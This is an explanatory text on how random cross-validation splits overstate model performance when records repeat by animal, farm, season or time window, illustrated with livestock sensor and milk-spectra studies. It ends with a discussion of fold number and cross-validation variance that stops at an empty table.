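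Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, trained a random forest on smartphone voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, with at least 100 recordings from each man. The model reached an AUC of 0.95 on a random split. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses among the men, which removed any true link between voice and disease, and the typical AUC was still 0.95. The model had learned to tell the men apart, and there was no sign that it had learned anything about Parkinson's.

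The same thing can happen at the level of farms. If every cow with ketosis came from farm 5, a model could score perfectly by detecting that farm's silage or spectrometer. A split by cow would not lower the score, because farm 5 would still have cows in both the training and test data. Holding out one farm at a time would reveal the problem but not solve it. With farm 5 held out, the training data would contain no sick cows, and with any other farm held out, the test data would contain none. To separate the effects of the disease from those of the farm, the data must include farms with both sick and healthy cows.

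Smaller differences between farms also raise the score. Suppose ketosis affects 30% of the cows on six farms and 10% on the other six. A model that only detects which kind of farm a cow lives on has an AUC of 0.66, though it can't distinguish any two cows on the same farm.

Each cow's label is fixed in the grass study too, because the researchers recorded each cow on only one allowance. Shafiullah and colleagues put more weight on the random split, arguing that a working system would keep adding records from the farm's own cows. That is a sensible reason to include known cows in training, but a farmer wants a warning when a cow goes from enough grass to too little, and no cow in the data made that change. A model that had learned to recognize individual cows would keep giving a cow her old label after the change.

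### Neighbouring records and changing seasons

Records taken close together can be near-duplicates, which raises the score beyond the effect of sharing an animal. In *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data*, Ferdinandy, Gerencsér and colleagues (2020) recorded dogs and wolves with collar sensors and cut the signal into 1.3-second windows that started every half second. Each window therefore shares some raw signal with the two before it and the two after it. If 70% of windows go to training at random, the chance that all four neighbours of a test window are also in the test set is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so about 99% of test windows overlap with a training window. The random split gave much higher accuracy than holding out whole animals.

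Windows that don't overlap can still be near-duplicates. Jin and colleagues kept only bouts of eating or rumination that lasted at least three minutes, and cut them into separate ten-second windows. A three-minute bout gives 18 windows. If an analyst assigns the windows to five folds at random, each test window has on average about 14 others from the same bout in its training data.

*Temporal and Autoregressive Features for Cattle Behavior Classification* illustrates how much a neighbouring record can help a model. The study tested models on cattle that were not in the training data and averaged the F1 scores for four behaviours. Without any information about the previous behaviour, the average was 0.69. When the model received the true label of the previous observation, the average rose to 0.94, and the F1 for rumination rose from 0.26 to 0.95. A farm would not have that label, and when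 the researchers replaced it with the model's own previous prediction, the average was 0.68 or lower. Under a random split, a flexible model can get much the same information as the true label from a near-duplicate in the training data, even though the split doesn't provide the label directly.

Near-duplicates make part of the noise in the four-part sum predictable. Suppose 1.5 of the noise variance of 2 comes from conditions that last a few minutes, and only 0.5 is specific to a single window. The ceiling is then 0.95 for a random split of sensor windows, but still 0.8 for predictions for the same cow on another day.

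Days within one season also resemble each other, because the cows on a farm eat from the same batch of silage and have the same weather for weeks at a time. Suppose that 2 of the farm variance of 3 is permanent and the other 1 is specific to one farm in one season. For next season's records, the best possible R² is 0.7 for known cows and 0.5 for new cows on known farms. A random split across all the seasons can still reach 0.8, because it trains on other records from the test record's own farm and season. Yuval and Rosset discuss the equivalent case of people measured on different days. For a known person on a new day, the usual prediction includes the person's estimated effect and sets the unknown effect of the day to zero.

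The relation between measurements and outcome may also change. Suppose a one-unit rise in some milk component goes with a rise in ketones of 1.2 units in one season and 0.8 in the next. A model trained on equal numbers of records from both seasons learns a slope of about 1.0, which is wrong by 0.2 in each. A model trained on the first season alone is wrong by 0.4 in the second, so this part of its squared error is four times as large. *Common pitfalls in evaluating model performance*, a study of prediction in agriculture, used simulated spectra and forage samples from several seasons and found that random cross-validation overestimates performance when it ignores differences between seasons or herds.

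### The dispute between Saeb and Little

Saeb and colleagues argued that models meant to diagnose new patients should be tested on people left out of training. They used a public dataset of 30 people who carried a smartphone during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, and trained a random forest to identify the activity. With a random split of the records, the error was about 2% however many people they included. When they tested on people left out of training, the error fell from 27% with two people in the dataset to 7% with 30.

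That experiment could not show which figure was right, so they also simulated patients and healthy people, with 100 records each, and then generated ten new people to measure the true error. The split by person came closer to the true error, and the random split greatly underestimated it. They also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 of them had used random splits of records.

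Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed the paper, disagreed in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues. He instead modelled each record as the result of picking one of a set of people at random and then drawing from that person's own distribution. Under this model, the records cluster by person but the draws are independent, so a random split meets the textbook conditions. Holding out a whole person does not, because the training and test records then come from different distributions. As evidence he used voice data from people with Parkinson's disease, in which the average correlation between a person's successive records was only 0.06.

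Little also argued that removing a person may remove part of the pattern the model needs. The higher error could then come from underfitting (learning too little of the pattern), and the random split might not be too optimistic. He thought the real fault was the confounded data. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age, and a split by person will not prevent it. Readers might then trust the result only because the study used the recommended split.

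In their reply, Saeb and colleagues argued that the split should match how the model will be used. A diagnostic tool will be used on people it has no data on. With a random split of records from a small study, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's from the length of a person's nose, because nose length can identify people whose records are in both the training and test sets. For following a known patient over time, they preferred training on earlier records and testing on later ones to splitting at random.

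The two sides mean different things by independence. Once the farm and animal effects in the dairy example are fixed, two records of a cow are independent, as in Little's model. Across all the cows and farms that might have been in the data, the two records have a covariance of 5, because they share both effects. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, formalized this distinction in the same article, writing that a score for known subjects should be conditional on the subject, while a score for new subjects should average over subjects. Little's test for correlation within each person could not settle the disagreement, because it measures correlation around the person's own average and so ignores the offset shared by all their records.

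Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated Little's model with 20 people whose averages differed but no effect of disease. A random split gave an AUC of 0.89, when the true value for new people was 0.5. This result is strong evidence against using random splits for diagnosis, even if Little's assumptions are right. They also simulated people who did not differ on average but whose successive records were correlated, again with no disease effect. The AUC was 0.80 with a random split and 0.57 with a split by person.

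Little was partly right about underfitting. In a second smartphone task, where people tapped the screen, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting when they held out people from a group of 22, but these largely disappeared with 290 people. Even so, the poor score with 22 people was a fair estimate of how a model trained on so few would perform. Little's warning about confounds like age applies to every split, and his suggestion to run both splits and investigate any difference is good.

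Researchers still split repeated measurements at random. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review, describes two studies that pooled all participants' days of data and assigned the days to folds at random, and one that held out whole participants.

### When a random split does no harm

Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that cross-validation needs no correction, even when records are correlated, if the held-out records relate to the remaining data in the same way as future records will relate to the training data. They dispute the view that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation. They attribute this view to Roberts and colleagues, among others, but Roberts and colleagues accept ordinary cross-validation for some uses. Yuval and Rosset show that the same condition is sufficient for any measure of error.

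For the dairy data, the condition holds and the 0.8 ceiling is correct if the model will fill in ketone values missing at random from the same cows and seasons. If it will instead predict next month's values for those cows, it should be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones.

A random split is also harmless if each group has only one record, because no group can then be in both the training and test sets. This must hold for every kind of group that will be new when the model is used. With one record from each of 300 cows, a random split is the same as a split by cow, but if each farm has 25 of those cows, the training and test sets will still share farms.

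A random split overstates performance only slightly if the groups don't differ in outcome once s(x) is taken into account, or if the features contain no information about the group. Saeb and colleagues accept the second case in principle but say they have never seen it in years of work with biomedical data. Even in that case, a small gap remains with only 12 farms, because the average the model learns includes the test farm. The farm effects add 2.75 to the error on known farms and 3.25 on a new one, a difference of 0.05 in R².

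More groups make the gap smaller, because it is harder to tell many animals apart than a few. In simulations by Saeb and colleagues, the gap shrank as the number of people rose from 4 to 32 but did not close. A dataset with 300 cows has some of this protection for cows but much less for farms, because a model has to tell only 12 farms apart and has about 100 records from each to learn from.

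## How large the overstatement is in livestock studies

Several research groups have measured the overstatement by testing models on the same livestock data under two or more splits. Their results range from no clear gap between splits to the loss of almost all predictive value. Most of the sensor studies tested on new animals from the same herd, and most of the milk studies tested on new farms.

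### New animals from the same herd

Jin and colleagues ran the most controlled of the recent comparisons. They tested six models on the same 132,887 ten-second windows of collar data from 19 goats, with each window labelled as eating, rumination or other behaviour. They scored the models by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three behaviours. In one test they assigned the windows to five folds at random, and in the other they held out one goat at a time, using the 15 goats that had enough windows of both eating and rumination.

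The random split gave the higher score for all six models, by 0.044 to 0.095. For example, a model using 250 hand-designed features of the signal scored 0.876 with random folds and 0.814 on new goats. Its shortfall from a perfect score was therefore half again as large on new goats, at 0.186 compared with 0.124.

For the same model, the drop was 0.034 for eating, 0.062 for rumination and 0.088 for other behaviour. Eating from a trough involves large, sustained head movements that are easy to recognize in any goat. Rumination involves little movement, so small differences between goats or their collars probably matter more.

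The drop also depended on the model. With one set of learned features, k-nearest neighbours lost 0.085 and boosted trees lost 0.066. The largest loss, 0.095, came from a model that used features from a network trained without labels to compress and reconstruct the raw signal. Such training preserves whatever is prominent in the signal, probably including the angle of each goat's collar.

These figures apply to new goats but not to new farms, because all 19 goats were castrated males housed in one building over the same nine days. An automatic labeller supplied 41% of the windows, and the researchers kept only those on which its votes were unanimous. Both scores are therefore probably higher than a collar would achieve on unselected data.

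The drop was larger in a study with fewer animals. *Impact of cross-validation designs on cattle behavior prediction* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of motion signals from six beef cows to predict four behaviours. Three conventional machine-learning models reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.96 on a random holdout, but only 0.72 to 0.82 on cows that were not in the training data. The accuracy of two neural networks fell from 0.90–0.92 to 0.76–0.82.

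The largest drop among earlier results is in Dickinson, Twining and colleagues (2021), *Limitations of using surrogates for behaviour classification of accelerometer data*. They put collars with motion sensors and magnetometers on nine pygmy goats and six captive Alpine ibex, and trained random forests to recognize nine behaviours in each species. With a random split, accuracy was 97.8% for the goats and 98.6% for the ibex. With whole animals held out, it fell to 57.8% for the goats and 65.5% for the ibex. The paper's text gives the ibex figure as 56.7%, but the drop exceeds 30 percentage points either way. The average F1 across behaviours fell further, from 0.96 for both species to 0.34 for the goats and 0.40 for the ibex.

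Near-duplicate records probably explain much of this. The final models used ten readings a second, and some features summarized a couple of seconds of signal. If each reading counted as a record, as the description implies, about 97% of the test readings in the random split had a training reading within a fifth of a second. The low scores in the split by animal also reflect a shortage of animals, since each goat model trained on only five or six goats. A model trained on the goats and tested on the ibex was right about 55% of the time, at most ten percentage points worse than a model trained on other ibex.

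Ferdinandy and colleagues got similar results on new animals, though they studied dogs and wolves rather than livestock. They trained each model on six animals and tested it on a seventh, where it classified eight behaviours with only 51% to 60% accuracy.

### New animals in a later year

In all of these comparisons, the training and test animals came from the same period. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, added a test on data from a year later. They classified beef cows on a German pasture as lying or standing, minute by minute, using data from a neck collar, a weather station, and a bolus (a sensor in the cow's rumen that records temperature and rumination). In 2024 they had data from all three sources for 72 cows. They tested the models trained on 2024 data on 43 cows that appeared only in the 2025 data. The table gives the macro F1 for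 boosted trees.

| Inputs | Random split | Split by cow | Leave-one-cow-out | New cows a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Collar and weather | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Collar and bolus | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Splitting by cow lowered the collar model's score by only 0.01, but it lowered the score of the model with all three data sources by 0.05. The extra sources did not help in the following year, when the collar alone performed best.

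The weather data may explain why. In 2024 the team observed the herd on only nine days, so a weather reading can identify the day and roughly the time. Cows in a herd often lie down together, so a model that can identify the time can probably predict a new cow's posture from what her herdmates were doing then. Splitting the data by day would prevent this, but splitting by cow does not, because the herdmates' records from the same morning stay in the training data. Uka and colleagues also point to the small number of observation days, and found that a simple classifier could tell the two years apart almost perfectly from the full set of inputs (AUC 0.99), but much less well from the collar data (AUC 0.69).

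Two of the drops in the table need careful interpretation. Leave-one-cow-out gave lower scores than the 80/20 split by cow even though it trains on more cows, so a smaller training set can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the team pooled all test minutes in the split by cow but averaged each cow's score in leave-one-cow-out, and several cows showed only one posture.

Performance fell sharply in the later year on every measure, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The reported average F1 score for the collar model was 0.54, but its scores of 0.87 for standing and 0.52 for lying average 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each posture that the model identified correctly, fell from 0.89 in leave-one-cow-out testing to 0.67 a year later for the collar, and from 0.93 to 0.62 for all three sources. Uka and colleagues found the two postures harder to separate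 within the 2025 data, which came from only three days, so some of the fall may be due to a harder test.

Photographs gave a more mixed result. In *BoviShift*, Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah (2026) collected photographs of 2,657 cattle listed by a marketplace in Bangladesh from 2021 to 2026, nearly always four per animal, and trained a neural network to estimate weight, age, height, breed and coat colour. When they split the 2021–2024 photographs at random, 899 of the 913 test animals also had photographs in the training data.

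Keeping all of an animal's photographs on the same side of the split changed the scores very little and improved some of them. The average error in weight rose from 35.3 to 36.8 kilograms, and the macro F1 for breed fell from 0.50 to 0.44. The error in height fell from 1.95 to 1.75 inches, and the macro F1 for colour rose from 0.885 to 0.896. The two splits had different test animals. Retraining the network from different random starting points also changed the weight error by far more than the 1.5-kilogram difference between the splits, with a standard deviation of 12 kilograms in the split by animal. Shagor and colleagues therefore decline to give a single figure for the effect of leakage.

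Testing on later years made more difference, but unpredictably. On cattle from 2025, the average error in weight was 64.4 kilograms, worse than the 61.1 from predicting the training average for every animal. On cattle from 2026, a network that had also trained on the 2024 animals had an error of 38.9 kilograms, compared with 64.5 from predicting the average. Colour predictions were better in 2025 than in 2026, with macro F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.66. The poor weight result for 2025 may be partly due to chance in training, since one of the three runs had an error of 45.9 kilograms. Even so, testing on only one of these years would have given a misleading picture of performance in the other.

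### New farms

The clearest recent results for new farms concern methane. Measuring a cow's methane is expensive, so breeders would like to predict it from the infrared spectrum that laboratories already record when they test her milk. van Breukelen, Pook and colleagues (2026), in *Using MIR spectra to predict methane*, tried this on Dutch Holstein cows with two kinds of methane measurement. GreenFeed units estimate a cow's methane in grams a day. Sniffers, which are cheaper and less accurate, measure the methane concentration in a cow's breath in the feed bin of a milking robot.

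Both tests predicted methane for cows that were not in the training data, but in one test the training data included other cows from the same farm. Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and measured methane.

| Measurement | Data | New cows on known farms | New farms, average | Worst farm | Best farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreenFeed | 1,541 records, 789 cows, 12 farms | 0.62 | 0.31 | −0.16 | 0.59 |
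| Sniffer | 8,940 records, 3,548 cows, 46 farms | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.30 | 0.39 |

Averaging the sniffer data over a shorter period raised accuracy for new cows on known farms to 0.42. With GreenFeed, the correlation halved on new farms, so the share of variation explained fell from about 38% to about 10%. On the worst farms the correlation was negative, so the model tended to rank the cows in the wrong order. A farmer could not know before buying the model whether their farm would be one of these.

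Root mean squared error rose from 79 to 102 grams a day for GreenFeed, but only from 225 to 236 parts per million for sniffers, although the sniffer correlation fell by two-thirds. The error barely shows that drop because the sniffer model had little accuracy to lose. Even a correlation of 0.40 reduces the error by only about 8% compared with predicting the average for every cow.

Wang's earlier study, *The genetic background of bovine milk infrared spectra* (2019), used sniffer data from 801 cows on ten Dutch farms and found that predictive accuracy almost disappeared on new farms. With one record per cow, a random split gave an R² of 0.49. Leaving out one farm at a time gave 0.01, and no farm exceeded 0.03. These values are evidently squared correlations, which do not measure the size of the prediction errors. The model's typical error on a new farm was 0.408 on Wang's logarithmic scale,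 while the standard deviation of all the measurements was 0.267. Predicting the overall average for every cow would therefore have been much more accurate.

Wang then checked where the 0.49 came from. Water absorbs some infrared wavelengths so strongly that those parts of the spectrum carry almost no information about the rest of the milk. A model that used only these wavelengths still reached an R² of 0.25 under the random split, but only 0.03 on new farms. Wang also shuffled the spectra among the cows of each farm, so that each cow's methane was paired with another cow's milk. The R² under the random split was still 0.44. When Wang shuffled the spectra across all the farms, the R² fell below 0.01. Nearly all of the original score therefore came from telling farms apart.

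The laboratory had analysed each farm's samples on a single day, and spectrometer readings drift over time. The methane sensors moved from farm to farm, and their readings depend on conditions such as airflow in the barn. So each farm had its own offset in the spectra and its own average methane, and the model could link the two. The link did not last even on the same farms. Wang trained a model on the first samples from 234 cows and tested it on second samples taken from the same cows about a month later. The R² was 0.81 on the training data and 0.07 on the later samples.

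Not every study found a loss on new farms. In *Comparison of machine learning and validation methods for high-dimensional accelerometer data*, Riaz, O'Grady and colleagues (2025) used a motion sensor on one hind leg to detect severe foot lesions among 383 cows on 11 Irish dairy farms. They compared random folds of cows with leave-one-farm-out for 11 combinations of model and data reduction. Leave-one-farm-out gave the higher average AUC for eight of the 11, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

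This result is weaker evidence against a gap than it seems. The models had little skill to begin with. The highest average AUC was 0.69, and no method detected more than 39.2% of the cows with lesions. Each model also trained on about 348 cows in the farm split, compared with about 306 in the random folds, which slightly favours the farm split. With only 11 farms, and a standard deviation between farms of about 0.11 for the best method, a gap of several hundredths could easily go unnoticed.

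The two splits did differ in calibration, which looked better with random folds. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates, so among cows with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should have lesions. AUC doesn't measure calibration. If a model overestimates the risk of every cow on a new farm by the same amount, its AUC there doesn't change, but a vet who acts on a fixed threshold will treat too many cows.

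Models that predict mastitis can transfer well between farms. In *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models*, researchers trained six models on milking-robot data and other records from three German dairy farms and tested them on a fourth, repeating this for each farm. On one farm, every model had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.96. On the farm with the weakest results, the best model reached 0.85. Because AUC can't exceed 1, a random split could have overstated any model's AUC on the better farm by at most 0.10. Four farms are too few to say how often models transfer this well.

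### When the split changes which model or input looks best

Researchers often compare options to choose a model or decide whether extra data are worth paying for. The gap often differs between the options, so it can affect these choices. In the grass allowance study by Shafiullah and colleagues, for example, the order of the models changed. Wang and colleagues saw a milder change. The conventional models were generally ahead on the random holdout, but one of the neural networks matched or beat them on new cows.

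In the goat study, one neural network had the highest macro F1 on new goats, 0.823, although two other models had beaten it in all five random folds. But when Jin and colleagues compared the models goat by goat, they found no significant difference between this network and the three models closest to it. The variation between goats was about five times the range of the averages for the five models trained with labels. An analyst with these results can't name a best model for new animals and might reasonably choose the one that needs the least computation.

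The value of extra inputs can change too. In *Assessing different cross-validation schemes for predicting novel traits using sensor data*, Adkinson, Abouhawwash and colleagues (2024) tested whether milk spectra help to predict dry matter intake, the weight of feed a cow eats, excluding the water in the feed. They had 19,942 weekly records from 1,812 US Holsteins in 46 experiments. Their basic model used body weight, weight change, the energy in the milk, and the cow's age and stage of lactation. The extended model added the spectra.

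Adding the spectra significantly improved predictions for new cows from known experiments, to an R² of 0.89 and an error of 1.59 kilograms a day. It brought no significant benefit when Adkinson and colleagues held out whole experiments or whole herds. On new herds, the basic model had an R² of 0.68 and an error of 2.55 kilograms a day. A company that tested only on new cows would have concluded that the spectra were worth using. Adkinson and colleagues argue that the herd test should carry more weight, because breeders would use such predictions almost entirely on farms without feed intake data.

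In *Integrating genomic and infrared spectral data improves the prediction of milk protein*, Baba, Pegolo and colleagues (2021) found the same effect, though smaller, with genetic data. They predicted nine measures of milk protein in 966 Brown Swiss cows from 85 Italian herds. Adding genetic data to the spectra improved predictions by 25% on average under repeated random splits and by 7% when they held out herds. The genetic data still helped on new herds, so collecting them might still be worthwhile, but the expected benefit would be much smaller.

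### What separates large gaps from small ones

The next table shows several of the gaps beside the number of groups and the number of records in each. A group is an animal in the rows for new animals and a farm in the rows for new farms.

| Study and outcome | What was new | Groups | Records per group | Score | Group known | Group new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson and colleagues, ibex behaviour | animal | 6 | about 52,000 readings | accuracy | 0.99 | 0.66 |
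| Dickinson and colleagues, goat behaviour | animal | 9 | about 44,000 readings | accuracy | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Jin and colleagues, goat behaviour | animal | 19 | about 7,000 windows | macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Uka and colleagues, posture from collar | animal | 72 | about 230 minutes | macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Shagor and colleagues, breed | animal | about 1,900 | 4 photographs | macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
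| Wang, methane by sniffer | farm | 10 | about 80 | squared correlation | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| van Breukelen and colleagues, methane by sniffer | farm | 46 | about 190 | correlation | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| van Breukelen and colleagues, methane by GreenFeed | farm | 12 | about 130 | correlation | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Gaps tend to be larger when there are few groups with many records each, as Saeb and colleagues found in simulations. The pattern is rough because the studies use different scores and differ in many other ways, such as how closely spaced their records are. Collecting data from more animals would narrow the gap and raise the score for new animals.

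The number of groups can't fully explain the size of the gap, because Uka and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 for the collar and 0.05 for all the sensors on the same cows. The gap also depends heavily on how much information the inputs contain about the group, as Wang's methane data show. A model that used only the fat, protein and lactose percentages had an R² of 0.02 under the random split and 0.04 on new farms. Methane differed between farms as much for this model as for the one with the full spectrum, but the three percentages apparently contained no usable information about the farm or the day of analysis. This model also had no predictive skill, so a small gap does not mean that a model is good.

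Large differences in methane between farms also contributed to Wang's gap. In an earlier analysis of largely the same data, the combination of measurement day and milking robot accounted for 56% of the variation, and this combination mainly reflects differences between farms. Wang found no sign of the problem in older studies that predicted milk fat and protein composition from the spectra of cows on almost 400 farms. The laboratory in those studies had analysed milk from about 20 farms on the same day, so a drift in the spectrometer on one day affected many farms at once. The average milk composition of 20 farms is also unlikely to change much from one day to the next.

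The gap also shrinks when the inputs change with the outcome in much the same way everywhere, as they do for eating from a trough and, apparently, for mastitis on the four German farms. Such outcomes are hard to identify without testing with both splits.

The dairy dataset has only 12 farms, and a laboratory may well have analysed the milk one farm at a time, so the differences between farms could be large. Wang's shuffling test is an easy way to check how much this matters. The analyst swaps the milk measurements among cows on the same farm, leaves the ketone values in place, and repeats the random split. If the R² barely falls, the model was predicting the farm's average ketone level and had learned little about individual cows.

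## Choosing between holdout, k-fold and leave-one-out on a small dataset

After deciding which records to keep together, the analyst chooses how much data to hold out at a time. Holding out a lot increases the training-size bias, while holding out a little, and only once, leaves so few test cases that the score depends heavily on which ones they are. Cross-validation eases this tradeoff, but the number of folds still matters when the dataset is small. The arithmetic is simplest for independent records, so this section covers them before turning to the 12 farms.

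### Two kinds of bias and variance

Advice about the number of folds often confuses the bias and variance of a model with the bias and variance of the estimate of its error. A model's bias is how far its predictions miss on average across many possible training sets, and its variance is how much they change from one training set to the next. The expected squared error on a new record is the noise variance plus the squared bias plus the variance. In the milk-yield example, the average yield of n cows has zero bias and a variance of σ²/n, so adding the noise variance σ² gives an error of σ²(1 + 1/n).

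The cross-validation score estimates this error. Its bias is the difference between its average over many datasets and the final model's expected error. Its variance is how much it would change from one dataset to the next. Baygin and colleagues point out that a large test set can give a precise score for an erratic model, while a small one gives an uncertain score even for a steady model. The number of folds changes the estimate but not the final model, unless the folds are also used to tune the model.

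### The cost of training on fewer records

Training-size bias is easiest to calculate for least-squares regression. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of p normally distributed features plus noise with variance σ², and the analyst estimates the p coefficients from n records, with no intercept. The expected squared error on a new record is then

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

The fraction represents the error added by estimating the coefficients, and it rises steeply as p approaches n. The table shows the formula's values for 100 records with σ² = 1.

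| Scheme | Records in each fit | Expected error, 10 features | Expected error, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 100 | 1.112 | 1.678 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 1.114 | 1.690 |
| 10-fold | 90 | 1.127 | 1.816 |
| 5-fold | 80 | 1.145 | 2.026 |
| Holdout, half hidden | 50 | 1.256 | 5.444 |

With 10 features, holding out half the data overstates the final model's error by 13%, 5-fold by 3%, 10-fold by about 1% and leave-one-out by 0.1%. With 40 features, 5-fold overstates it by 21%, and holding out half the data gives an estimate more than three times the final model's error.

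*Cross-Validation Methods*, a section of an online statistics text, describes the schemes as estimating different points on the learning curve, which plots expected error against the number of training records. The bias therefore depends on how steep the curve is at the dataset's size. With 1,200 independent records and 10 features, the curve is nearly flat, and 5-fold overstates the error by only 0.2%. An analyst can check the steepness by running both 5-fold and 20-fold. If 20-fold gives a clearly better score, error is still falling quickly as training records are added, and the extra folds are worth the added computation.

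Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, measured the bias of cross-validation on real data. He used a decision-tree learner and naive Bayes on six datasets of more than 500 records each, and on one with random labels. From each dataset he drew a small sample, at a size where more data would still have improved accuracy. He cross-validated on the sample and compared the result with the model's accuracy on all the remaining records, repeating this 50 times. Cross-validation clearly underestimated accuracy with two and five folds, gave reasonably good estimates with ten, and was almost unbiased with twenty.

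Using fewer folds can also overestimate the final model's accuracy, if the model gets worse with more training data. On a dataset about vehicles, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell by more than 4% as Kohavi gave it more records.

### How uncertain a small holdout is

For a model with true accuracy a and a test set of h independent records, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/h). With 20 test records and 80% accuracy, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors of 80% is 62% to 98%. A model with a true accuracy of only 70% would get at least 16 of 20 right about one time in four, so a holdout of this size can easily favour the worse of two models.

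Holding out more records makes the score more precise but shrinks the training set. With 100 records, holding out half lowers the standard error to 5.7 points but leaves only 50 for training. In 5-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 80 records and every record is tested once. Kohavi proved that the variance of the score is a(1 − a)/n if leaving out records doesn't change the models' predictions, which gives a standard error of 4 points for 100 records. Real models differ somewhat between folds, so 4 points is approximate, but the advantage over a single holdout is large. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a review, advises against the holdout for small datasets.

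The h in the formula counts independent cases, so grouped data make a holdout less precise than the number of rows suggests. If the analyst holds out 60 of the 300 cows, the test set has 240 records. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.6 points if those records were independent. If the model is either right about all four of a cow's records or wrong about all four, there are only 60 independent cases and the standard error is 5.2 points. If the aim is to predict for new farms, holding out two farms gives only two independent cases.

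### Does leave-one-out have a high variance?

Textbooks often warn that leave-one-out has low bias but high variance. Any two of its training sets differ by a single record, so the fitted models are almost identical and their errors are highly correlated. An average of highly correlated numbers varies more than an average of less correlated ones. R4DS's *Bias-Variance Tradeoff and k-fold Cross-Validation*, a set of study notes for data scientists, repeats this argument and concludes that five or ten folds are better.

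O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that the argument does not hold in general. Every record affects the score through its own error when it is in the test set and through the models it helps fit when it is in the training set. A record's validation weight v is its share of all the test predictions, and its training weight w is its share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

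In k-fold cross-validation, each record's validation weight (its share of all test predictions) and training weight (its share of all training-set places) are both exactly 1/n. In repeated random splitting, both weights vary by chance. For example, ten random splits that each hold out 240 of 1,200 records give 2,400 test predictions. A record in four of the test sets has a validation weight of 4/2,400, twice the average, and a training weight of 1/1,600, which is below average. A record in none of the test sets has a validation weight of zero and a training weight of 1/960.

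For a measure that averages over records, such as squared error, the variance of the score is approximately

$$\sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\gamma_0\sum_i v_i w_i$$

Here σ_V² is the variance of the error a record contributes when tested, σ_T² is the variance of its effect on the fitted model's expected error when used for training, and γ₀ is the covariance of the two. The exact formula has further terms for the joint effects of two or more records. The sum above has its minimum, (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n, when all the weights equal 1/n. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of folds, so to this approximation k-fold has the same variance for every k, as long as the three constants barely change with the training size.

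#### Sampling variance and split noise

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into two parts. Sampling variance comes from which records happened to be in the dataset. It is what would remain if the analyst averaged the score over every possible split, and it is the same for all schemes that train on the same number of records. Split noise comes from the random assignment of records to training and test sets, and it is the only part that repeating the procedure with new splits reduces.

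Repeated random splitting gives a noisier estimate than k-fold for the same number of fits, because it tests some records more often than others. If the variance from training is negligible, k random splits that each hold out 1/k of the records have 2 − 1/k times the variance of a single k-fold run, which is 1.8 times for five splits and 1.9 times for ten. Coming within 5% of the variance of 5-fold would take 80 random splits.

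The spread between repeated runs is a poor measure of a score's uncertainty because it captures only the variation from how the data are split, which is usually the smaller part. In the simulations in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), practical estimates of the variance fell far below the true value, especially with small test sets.

#### Why overlapping training sets matter less than they seem to

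Overlap between training sets makes the errors correlated in every version of k-fold. According to O'Connell and Speiser, shared training records add covariance between two held-out errors roughly in proportion to the number of shared records divided by the square of the training-set size.

With 100 records and leave-one-out, any two models share 98 of their 99 training records. Dividing the number of shared records by the square of the training set size gives 98/99², or 0.010. With 5-fold, the models for two records in different folds share 60 of their 80 training records, which gives 60/80², or 0.0094. But about a fifth of all pairs are in the same fold, so the same model predicts both records, which gives 80/80², or 0.0125. The average over all pairs is again 0.010. The textbook argument considers the correlation between folds but not within them.

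Leave-one-out has no variance from randomly assigning records to folds, because there is only one way to leave out each record once. Its total variance is therefore the lowest of any k-fold scheme, provided that the sampling variance does not increase with the size of the training set. Under a further condition on how records interact, one run of 50-fold has a lower variance than ten runs of 5-fold, although both require 50 fits.

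#### The conditions and the numerical checks

The theory's most important condition is that the records are independent draws from one population. O'Connell and Speiser leave dependent records to future research, so the theory does not apply directly to a dataset with four records per cow. The splits must not depend on the data, and the model must not depend on the order of its training records. The result that the variance is the same for every k also requires the joint effects of several records to be small. One-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts with the outcome of the most similar training record, does not meet this requirement. In their simulations of this method, interactions between records accounted for about 40% of the variance, whether the dataset had 250 records or 4,000.

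They checked the formulas by simulating 100,000 datasets at each of three sizes and fitting a smoother, which predicts with a weighted average of nearby training outcomes. The predicted variances were within 6% of the measured ones. The approximate formula above, which leaves out joint effects, was off by up to 23%. The table gives the measured variances as multiples of the leave-one-out variance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

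| Scheme | Squared error, 250 records | Squared error, 1,000 records | Brier score, 250 records | Brier score, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
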